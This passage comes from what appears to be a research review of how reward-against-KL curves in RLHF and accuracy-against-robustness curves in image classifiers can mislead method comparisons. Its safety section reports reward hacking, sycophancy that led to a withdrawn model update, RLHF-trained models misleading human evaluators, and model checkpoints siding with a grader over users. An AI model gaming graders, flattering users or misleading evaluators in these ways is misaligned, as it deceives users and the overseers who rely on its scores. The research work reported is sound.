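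Because PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n, best-of-n looks better at low KL and deteriorates at a lower KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. In this setup, best-of-n is therefore the better choice if KL is limited to a few nats, but PPO is better if any KL is allowed. They concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied, although it gives clean trends within any one method. KL may still be a suitable axis for people who care about drift for its own sake.

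The gold model only stands in for human judgment. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also can't detect cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest possible gain is roughly

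σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the gold reward across answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines a limit from KL with a limit from the data. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and choosing it uses about log n nats of KL, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data contain M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In the paper's model, the data give no information about any other answer, so the most one can do is pick the best of those 2pM. Once K exceeds about log(pM), additional KL gives no further gain.

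This limit on useful KL grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1, 600 comparisons support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6. Collecting 500 times as much data roughly doubles the useful KL and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result for √(log M). The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they didn't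 test trained language models, and no people judged the answers.

The rule gives reason to doubt comparisons at large KL. Suppose two teams fit a reward model to 10,000 comparisons and compare their methods at up to 20 nats. By the rule, the data support about 9.2 nats at most. If one method pulls ahead only between 10 and 20 nats, its lead probably comes from errors in the reward model. The lead could still be real if much of the method's earlier KL came from changes unrelated to reward, as tends to happen with PPO, so that it reached the limit late. The limit may also be higher in practice, because the proof treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can learn from one answer about similar ones.

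### DPO against PPO

The best-known victory on a reward-against-KL curve belongs to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It works by running the exact solution of the RLHF objective backwards. If a model π is optimal for some reward r, then

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the term with Z cancels. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model. Let Δ be log[π/π_ref] for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. DPO adjusts the language model to minimise the average of

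log(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

which is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the language model's own log ratios in place of the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In their 22 runs, DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and they wrote that its tradeoff "strictly dominates PPO". DPO even beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward, which was a sentiment classifier's output. The curve plotted reward from the same classifier, so it was a gold-reward curve, and errors in a learned proxy can't explain the result.

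DPO's lead at first carried over to a harder task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's in 58% of cases. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The evidence from dialogue was weaker. The only available PPO model was a public one that did no better than a base model, so best-of-128 served as a rough stand-in for PPO.

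In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite ranking. They also tested iterated DPO, which generates new answers in each round, labels them automatically and trains again.

| | Supervised start | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
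| Helpfulness score in the same safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of dialogue answers, GPT-4 preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The paper's summary claims that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases. This is slightly too strong, because iterated DPO had a marginally higher safety rate, and on a second programming test the smallest model did a little better with supervised training alone. The study compared finished models and reports no reward-against-KL curve for them, so its results contradict the 2023 ranking of the methods but don't retest the graph that ranking was based on.

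Part of the explanation is where the training answers come from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that PPO trains on answers the current model has just written, while DPO trains on a fixed collection written beforehand. DPO therefore takes less compute, but its results depend more on how well the collection matches the model. Xu and colleagues first used DPO with safety comparisons from another source on a model trained on general instructions, and only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Supervised training on safe answers from the safety dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original model. In the 2023 summarisation experiment, by contrast, the comparisons came from a model similar to DPO's starting model, which probably helped DPO.

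A model can minimize the DPO loss while moving far from the reference model. In a small example, the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a model can reach that minimum while giving the third answer 90% of the time, even though that answer never appears in the data. PPO can't produce this model, because its KL penalty would be infinite. The problem would also be visible on a reward-against-KL graph, but not in the training loss. In a simulation with eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem, with DPO raising the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

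Tuning matters as well. With a small batch size, PPO solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the supervised model it started from. Normalising the training signal, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised this to 44.4%. Iterated DPO solved 34.2%, more than the untuned PPO but less than the tuned one. Because the reference model moved, the penalty in the best version of PPO no longer measured drift from the starting model, which is what the KL axis shows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in 2026 that results varied widely between PPO settings, which makes it more likely that tuning explains a good part of the disagreement.

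Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of where the training answers come from. They used the same loss throughout: IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss instead of a logistic one. The online version trained on the current model's own answers and the offline version on a fixed dataset. They evaluated the results with an 11-billion-parameter gold model and plotted them against KL for four datasets, on summaries, helpfulness, open chat and harmlessness. Online training was generally ahead at equal KL and had the higher peak on all four, although the peaks were close on open chat and harmlessness. The offline curves had the advantage of a hyperparameter search, while the online curves used a single setting.

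They then tried to close the gap by changing the offline data. Training on every answer the online run had produced, in shuffled order, helped little except on open chat. Training on answers from a strong, finished online model left the win rate low, so better answers were not enough. Offline models were better than online models at recognising which of two answers the gold model preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Their accuracy on the original comparisons was 60–70%, against less than 50% for online models. Changing the loss or using larger models didn't remove the gap either. Data resembling the answers that the starting model already gave did help. A curve for an offline method therefore reflects how well one dataset matches one starting model, and the ranking may not hold for another pair.

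Gold-reward curves look more dependable when the methods share their data. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO, SLiC and several new variants on the same summaries. Once β was varied for each method, their curves were similar and had similar peaks. A different judge, a prompted language model, also rated their summaries about equal, which agreed with the curves. However, the best β was about 1 for some methods and about 10 for others, so a comparison at one shared value would have shown a difference that tuning removes.

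DPO, IPO and SLiC do without a reward model, but quality can still peak and then fall as optimisation continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this over-optimisation with all three methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### Where the reward model's errors lie

The worse method can have the better proxy curve, even with perfect tuning and identical data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers and two alternative proxies, small enough to calculate exactly.

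| Answer | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Proxy A scores two rare answers, d and e, far too high. Proxy B scores answer a too high, although it is both the most common answer and the worst. Wahi tracks best-of-n and the exponential reweighting that solves the RLHF objective across a range of settings. Those settings end at different KLs, so to make the comparison fair, the figures below are calculated from the exact distributions at equal KL.

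| | KL in nats | Proxy reward, reweighting | Proxy reward, best-of-n | True reward, reweighting | True reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A, n = 9 | 1.21 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.666 | 0.678 |
| Proxy B, n = 2 | 0.165 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.179 |

Reweighting necessarily leads on proxy reward in both rows because its curve is the best possible. On true reward, it loses with proxy A but wins with proxy B. The two rows compare the same methods and differ only in where the proxy's errors are.

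This is because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reweighting also uses their size. Under proxy B, the excellent answer c scores 0.85, just behind the worthless answer a at 0.90, so reweighting raises the probability of both. Best-of-n ignores how small the gap is and returns answer a 75% of the time, against 71% for reweighting. Under proxy A, using the size of the scores does harm, because reweighting returns the overrated answer e 6.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for best-of-n.

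With proxy A, the methods differ so little that the choice between them would hardly matter. With proxy B, both methods do worse than the reference model (average true reward 0.31), which is a bigger problem than the difference between them. Optimising against proxy B lowers true reward from the start, even at a KL that most people would consider harmless.

We also can't use distance from the reference model to tell which of two models exploits a proxy more. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference model is equally likely to give each of three equally worthless answers, but one of them scores 1 on the proxy. A model 0.013 nats from the reference gives that answer 40% of the time, while a model 0.28 nats away gives it 15% of the time because it has shifted probability to the other answers.

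KL does limit how much optimisation can increase the proxy's average overestimate if the proxy's errors are bounded, unlike the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues considered. If the errors all lie within a range of width W, the increase is at most W√(KL/2). For best-of-9 with proxy A, W is 1 and the bound is 0.78, while the actual increase is 0.12. The bound is too loose to rank methods that differ by a few hundredths.

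### Safety outcomes

The experiments above provide little evidence about whether a method with a winning curve produces a safer model. The closest test used Tang and colleagues' harmlessness dataset, where online training reached a slightly higher peak on a safety-related score plotted against KL. Xu and colleagues compared safety without plotting a curve. In their comparison, iterated DPO and PPO were less than half a percentage point apart on safety but far apart on helpfulness, so a safety rate near its maximum may reveal little about how methods differ. Both studies used a model as the judge.

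Other work shows that the reward axis can fail to measure quality, but does not test a reward-against-KL curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes many such failures to compression. A reward model reduces the many things people value in an answer to a single number. That number still reflects traits that often go with approval, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user (called sycophancy when it comes at the expense of truth), and these traits are easier to produce than better reasoning.

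In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to the company, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that was limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good. The incident is evidence that approval can rise while a model gets worse, but we can't tell from it whether the updated model would have won on a reward-against-KL curve.

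Human judgement can also fail as a gold standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. Evaluators, who had limited time, approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The study compared models before and after RLHF and didn't compare methods by their curves. Still, it suggests that putting human ratings on the vertical axis may not fix the graph, because training made those ratings less accurate.

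Changing a prompt can mislead an automatic judge even if the model's weights stay the same. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

These failures can occur even when a model doesn't know it is being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models also learn to pursue whatever they believe the grader rewards. Telling a model what the grader likes can't settle this. If the model then writes code in the grader's preferred style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes that style too. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore used invented documents to train models to believe that the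 grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preferences the models followed.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This result is about more training within one run, so it doesn't show which training method is safer. But it matters for interpreting reward-against-KL curves, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader will score well on whatever the grader checks, and its reward will be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In 2022 Gao and colleagues could set aside this kind of strategic behaviour because their models were too weak for it, but that assumption is now much harder to defend.

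### Ensembles and forgetting

The case for the curves is strongest when the vertical axis shows gold reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used such curves to find a method that helps. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score (so that one model's high score isn't enough), and the mean minus a penalty when the scores disagree. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

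With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples, or a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. Optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation with flipped labels, but optimising either of the two more cautious scores did not. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

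A proxy curve would have measured this improvement poorly. The lowest of five scores can never exceed their mean, so the cautious method would look worse on its own proxy even if it produced identical answers. The gold model made the comparison fair by scoring every method in the same way. But the gold model was again a stand-in for people, and an ensemble can't remove errors that all five models share.

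Direct evidence also supports the KL axis as a measure of how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) trained models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning, then measured how much their performance on other tasks declined. The KL between the trained and original models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted the decline. In a simplified task with handwritten digits, results from both methods fell on a single curve relating forgetting to KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for the relationship, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

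Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened on KL, so their evidence is more than a correlation. They constructed supervised training data to teach the new task with the least possible KL. Although supervised learning normally causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, models trained on these data achieved a better balance between learning and forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In this case, a method designed to do well on the proxy also did well on the outcome that the proxy stands for.

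The relationship was weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which tested it across several language models, methods and datasets. Reinforcement learning again had lower KL and less forgetting, but the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated KL from 100 examples, and noise in those estimates may have weakened the correlation.

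Both results concern KL(π_ref ‖ π), but most of these graphs plot KL(π ‖ π_ref). If the horizontal axis is meant to represent lost abilities, there is therefore better evidence for plotting KL(π_ref ‖ π).

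## What does an accuracy-against-robustness curve for image classifiers leave out?

Testers measure robust accuracy by counting the images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. The count depends on how good the attack is and on which changes the tester lets the attacker make, even though it looks like a more direct measurement than a learned reward. Changing either has reversed rankings between methods.

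### How training trades accuracy for robustness

Adversarial training took its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

average over images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y is its label, L is the loss and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Most work uses the L∞ limit, under which S contains every change that shifts no pixel value by more than ε. The usual ε on small photographs is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

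Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then cuts back any change larger than ε and repeats. Training adjusts the weights using the altered image instead of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that it reached similar losses each time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their best network kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

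TRADES, the two-term method of Zhang and colleagues from the first section, rests on splitting robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the loss as

L(θ, x, y) + β max KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)),

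where p(x) is the network's probabilities over the labels and x′ is any allowed alteration of x. The second term doesn't involve the true label. At β = 0 this is ordinary training. As β grows without limit, the best network is one that gives every image the same answer. Values in between trace the tradeoff curve.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Testers count an image as robust when an attack fails to find an allowed change that fools the classifier, even though such a change may exist. Apart from sampling error, measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between the two a model's obscurity to the attack. One method's measured lead over another is its true lead plus the difference in their models' obscurity,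 and testing on more images doesn't remove that difference.

Uesato and colleagues' clearest example is PixelDefend, a defence from 2017. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable under a generative model of photographs. The adjustment takes many steps, and a gradient calculated back through all of them almost vanishes, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The strongest attack in the original tests altered images to fool the undefended classifier, in the hope that they would fool the defended one too. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend scored 75%, while an adversarially trained network scored 47% against PGD at the same ε.

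They then attacked PixelDefend with a method that needs no gradients. It compares the classifier's outputs on pairs of slightly different images and uses the differences to estimate how to change the image. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%. The same attack left the adversarially trained network at 51%, so it was weaker than PGD against that network, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. PixelDefend had led by 28 points and now trailed by about 37. The 10% is an upper bound, because the attack took a lot of computation and a longer search might have fooled the defence on more images.

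Three defences for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, did even worse. The limit here was 2/255.

| Defence | Accuracy in a test like the original | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |

The denoiser had won a competition in which it faced over 100 attacks, none of them designed with knowledge of the defence. Its high score is some evidence of robustness to attackers who don't know the defence. But the usual curve is supposed to show robustness to attackers who do know it, which the competition didn't test.

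All of these defences raised the proxy score by making the test less effective, which is the causal Goodhart effect described earlier. Adversarial training is less prone to this because it depends on a working attack. Training can't remove weaknesses that the attack fails to find.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers responded by standardising the attack. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings for the tester to choose. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the four as versions of PGD with different losses. The third looks for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes, and the fourth, Square, needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

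The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences with AutoAttack and restricts which kinds of defence may enter, because certain features had repeatedly stopped standard attacks from working. Its organisers also worried that developers would tailor defences to AutoAttack, so they invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences and rank each entry by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES) as of April 2026.

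| Entry | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Adaptive smoothing (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
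| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Later attacks lowered the older methods' robust accuracy by only a few points. Mądry and colleagues originally reported 46%, and Zhang and colleagues about 57%.

A weak attack can still make a method look better than it is. MeanSparse, for example, inserts an extra operation into the already trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the modified network's robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the original's, and its ordinary accuracy is only slightly lower. But under an attack that works around the extra operation by substituting an approximate gradient for it, its robust accuracy is 0.6 points lower than the original's, so the original is better on both axes.

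Of the 99 entries, only three are undominated when we use the lowest known robust accuracy for each. They are the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, which each combine a robust network with a more accurate one. MixedNUTS has 1.5 points more ordinary accuracy than the Bartoldson network but 4.0 points less robust accuracy, so the frontier still has a tradeoff, though a much milder one than in 2019. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes, the leading entry has 75.22% ordinary and 42.66% robust accuracy.

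The leaderboard is a poor guide to which training method is best, because its entries also differ in network size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained their network on 300 million additional synthetic images. Without synthetic images, a loss called decoupled Kullback-Leibler gives 85.31% ordinary and 57.09% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is about 4 points higher than that of TRADES on the same architecture. With 20 million synthetic images and a slightly different network, the same loss gives 92.16% and 67.73%. Changing the data and network therefore raised robust accuracy by 10.6 points, more than twice the gain from the better loss.

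### From one limit to a whole range

Both AutoAttack and the leaderboard measure robustness at a single ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed measuring it at every ε with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. If the smallest change found for an image is 0.05, the image counts as robust at every ε below 0.05 and vulnerable at every ε of 0.05 or more. One run therefore gives the whole accuracy-perturbation curve. Because different attacks work best on different images, the researchers combine several and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. They chose the combination using 17 networks and tested it on 13 others.

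The results support AutoAttack at the standard L∞ limits, where people use it most. The new combination matched or beat AutoAttack there on only 5 of the 13 test networks and was weaker by 0.2 points on average. Under the L2 limit, which restricts the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks and lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

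Rankings depended heavily on the perturbation limit ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the limit varied, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Dong, Fu and colleagues had reported the same effect in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where the order of defences could also change with the number of attack steps. But Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose L∞ curves crossed above the standard limit, so the order of two networks at that limit will usually still be right if the changes in practice are somewhat larger.

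The paper also offers a quick way to reject a candidate. More searching can only lower a measured curve, so a new defence can be rejected if a short search already puts it below an established one that has been through a long search. This comparison is sound under that test, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is worse, since a better attack might still lower the established curve. All the attacks in the collection follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients, as PixelDefend did, could still get an undeserved lead. The authors acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that work without gradients.

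### Changes that the threat model doesn't allow

Even an exact measurement of robustness covers only S, the set of image changes the test allows. An attacker who can rotate, warp or recolour a photograph has no reason to stay within an L∞ limit.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of change: L∞, L2, L1 (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), changes to the JPEG encoding, and elastic warping. They trained against each type at several strengths and tested the networks with 32 attacks. Training against strong warping made networks more resistant to strong warping but less resistant to everything else. Training against L2 gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under the other four types, so a curve based only on L∞ attacks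 would have made L∞ training look better.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to defend against every change too small for people to notice. They measured the distance between two images by running both through a neural network and comparing its internal activations. To check this measure, they collected about 14,000 human judgements of whether pairs of images looked the same. The average distance for each type of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. They then ran adversarial training with a limit on this distance instead of the L∞ limit, calculating the distance with either the classifier itself or a separate network, AlexNet. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only images that the classifier still labels correctly under all four attacks.

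| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| TRADES, L∞ | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

On the usual graph, TRADES scores higher than both perceptual networks on accuracy and robustness, with a lead of more than 20 points on robustness. But when the attacker can pick any of the four kinds of change, the AlexNet version is six times as accurate as TRADES. These real results follow the same pattern as the invented example in the first section. The perceptual networks were not trained against any of the four attacks, so their advantage doesn't come from training for this particular test.

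The table also gives some support to the usual curve. TRADES is more robust than plain adversarial training under L∞ and under the other three attacks. The two methods are closely related and train against the same set of changes, so L∞ robustness seems a safe way to compare them, though not to compare either of them with perceptual training.

Perceptual training is not a general solution. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches within a bound set by their perceptual distance, reduced accuracy to 9.8% for the AlexNet version, 2.1% for the other version and 0.0% for TRADES.

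Scionis and colleagues found in 2026 that the problem persists in newer networks. On CIFAR-10, the network that ranked first over the whole range of L∞ limits ranked 16th of 20 under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0, which limits how many pixels may change. The ImageNet results were more encouraging, with three networks from one research group ranking in the top four under all four norms despite training only on L∞. Singh, Croce and Hein of that group report that part of the improvement came from replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a small stack of convolutions. This made the network more robust to L1 and L2 changes that it had never trained on. In 2019, Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 defences and likewise found that adversarially trained networks were the most robust, even under threat models outside their training.

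Go is a good game for studying attackers who adapt, because the rules fix what an opponent may do and every game has a clear winner. In 2022, researchers trained opponents that reliably beat a superhuman Go program by getting it to mishandle a large circular group of stones. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against newly trained attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the remedies stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the circular-group attack, so the programs hadn't learned to handle even the general type of position they had trained on. A curve plotting playing strength against the win rate versus known attackers would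 have shown a large improvement. Defences for language models face a similar difficulty, and their attackers are far less restricted.

### When the correct answer changes

The standard definition of robust error assumes that an allowed change never alters the correct label. This assumption fails for the striped line from the first section, because the attacker can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label. The perfect classifier gives the moved point its new correct label, which the definition always counts as an error.

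Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose comparing the classifier's answer at the altered point with the truth *at that point*. In symbols, the standard definition takes the largest value of KL(p_true(y | x) ‖ p(y | x′)) over the allowed x′, and theirs takes the largest value of KL(p_true(y | x′) ‖ p(y | x′)). Counting plain errors on the striped line, the two definitions give opposite rankings:

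| Classifier | Ordinary error | Standard robust error | Robust error against the truth at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The constant classifier has an error of 1 in the last column because the attacker can always reach a negative stripe.

This matters for real images only if small changes can alter what they show. Tramèr and colleagues showed that they can in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within limits at which defences were claimed to work. Many of the hardened networks still assigned the original label, and some had been mathematically proven to do so. Defences that made networks less sensitive to ordinary attacks made them less accurate on these images. A higher position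 on the robustness axis can therefore mean that a network's output stays the same when it should change.

An attack can easily change which digit people see in a handwritten image, because researchers use a large ε for digits and a few strokes separate one from another. This also happens on CIFAR-10, but less. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network leads the leaderboard, fitted scaling laws to adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The laws predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% however much computation developers used. In a small study, they then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because the attack had made some images stop looking like what they were labeled as. If that estimate is right, the leading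 network's 73.71% is about 16 points short of human performance instead of 26, and a network that scored 97% would be matching some labels that people no longer agree with.

### Is the tradeoff inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known argument that it is, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature that equals the label with probability p. It also has a great many weak features, each of which leans only slightly towards the label. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make all the weak ones lean the other way. They prove that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has robust accuracy of at most

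δ p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases, provided the attacker's shifts are too small to flip that feature. More data or a better algorithm cannot remove this tradeoff.

This model may not describe photographs well. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes. In the closest such pair of CIFAR-10 training images, the largest pixel difference was about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. A classifier could therefore label all of these images correctly and keep the same labels when pixels change by up to ε. On this view, the observed tradeoff arises because training methods fail to find such a classifier, or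 find one that doesn't generalise to new images.

Pang and colleagues place the cause in the definition. Under the standard one, even a model that knows the true label probabilities everywhere isn't optimally robust, as the striped line shows. Under theirs it is, so the conflict disappears by construction. Their definition is hard to use directly because nobody knows the true probabilities at altered points. But if one replaces KL with a true distance, the triangle inequality gives

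|R_standard − C| ≤ R_new ≤ R_standard + C,

where R_standard and R_new are the two robust errors and C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the allowed changes. Reducing the standard error is helpful at first, because it lowers the upper bound. Once the standard error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound on the new error. In a small simulation with C at about 0.12, the new error did begin to rise at around that point while the standard error kept falling. This is the same shape as proxy reward and gold reward in RLHF.

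The theory led Pang and colleagues to replace KL with squared error in existing training methods. The leaderboard allows a fair comparison with an earlier entry, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which used the same or nearly the same two architectures and also added 1 million synthetic images. On the smaller network, the new loss gives higher ordinary accuracy (88.61% against 87.33%) and higher robust accuracy (61.04% against 60.73%). On the larger one, its ordinary accuracy is higher (89.01% against 88.54%) but its robust accuracy is lower (63.35% against 64.20%). The loss seems useful, but it hasn't removed the tradeoff as the leaderboard measures it. The leaderboard couldn't confirm the theory either, because it scores every altered image against the label of the original.

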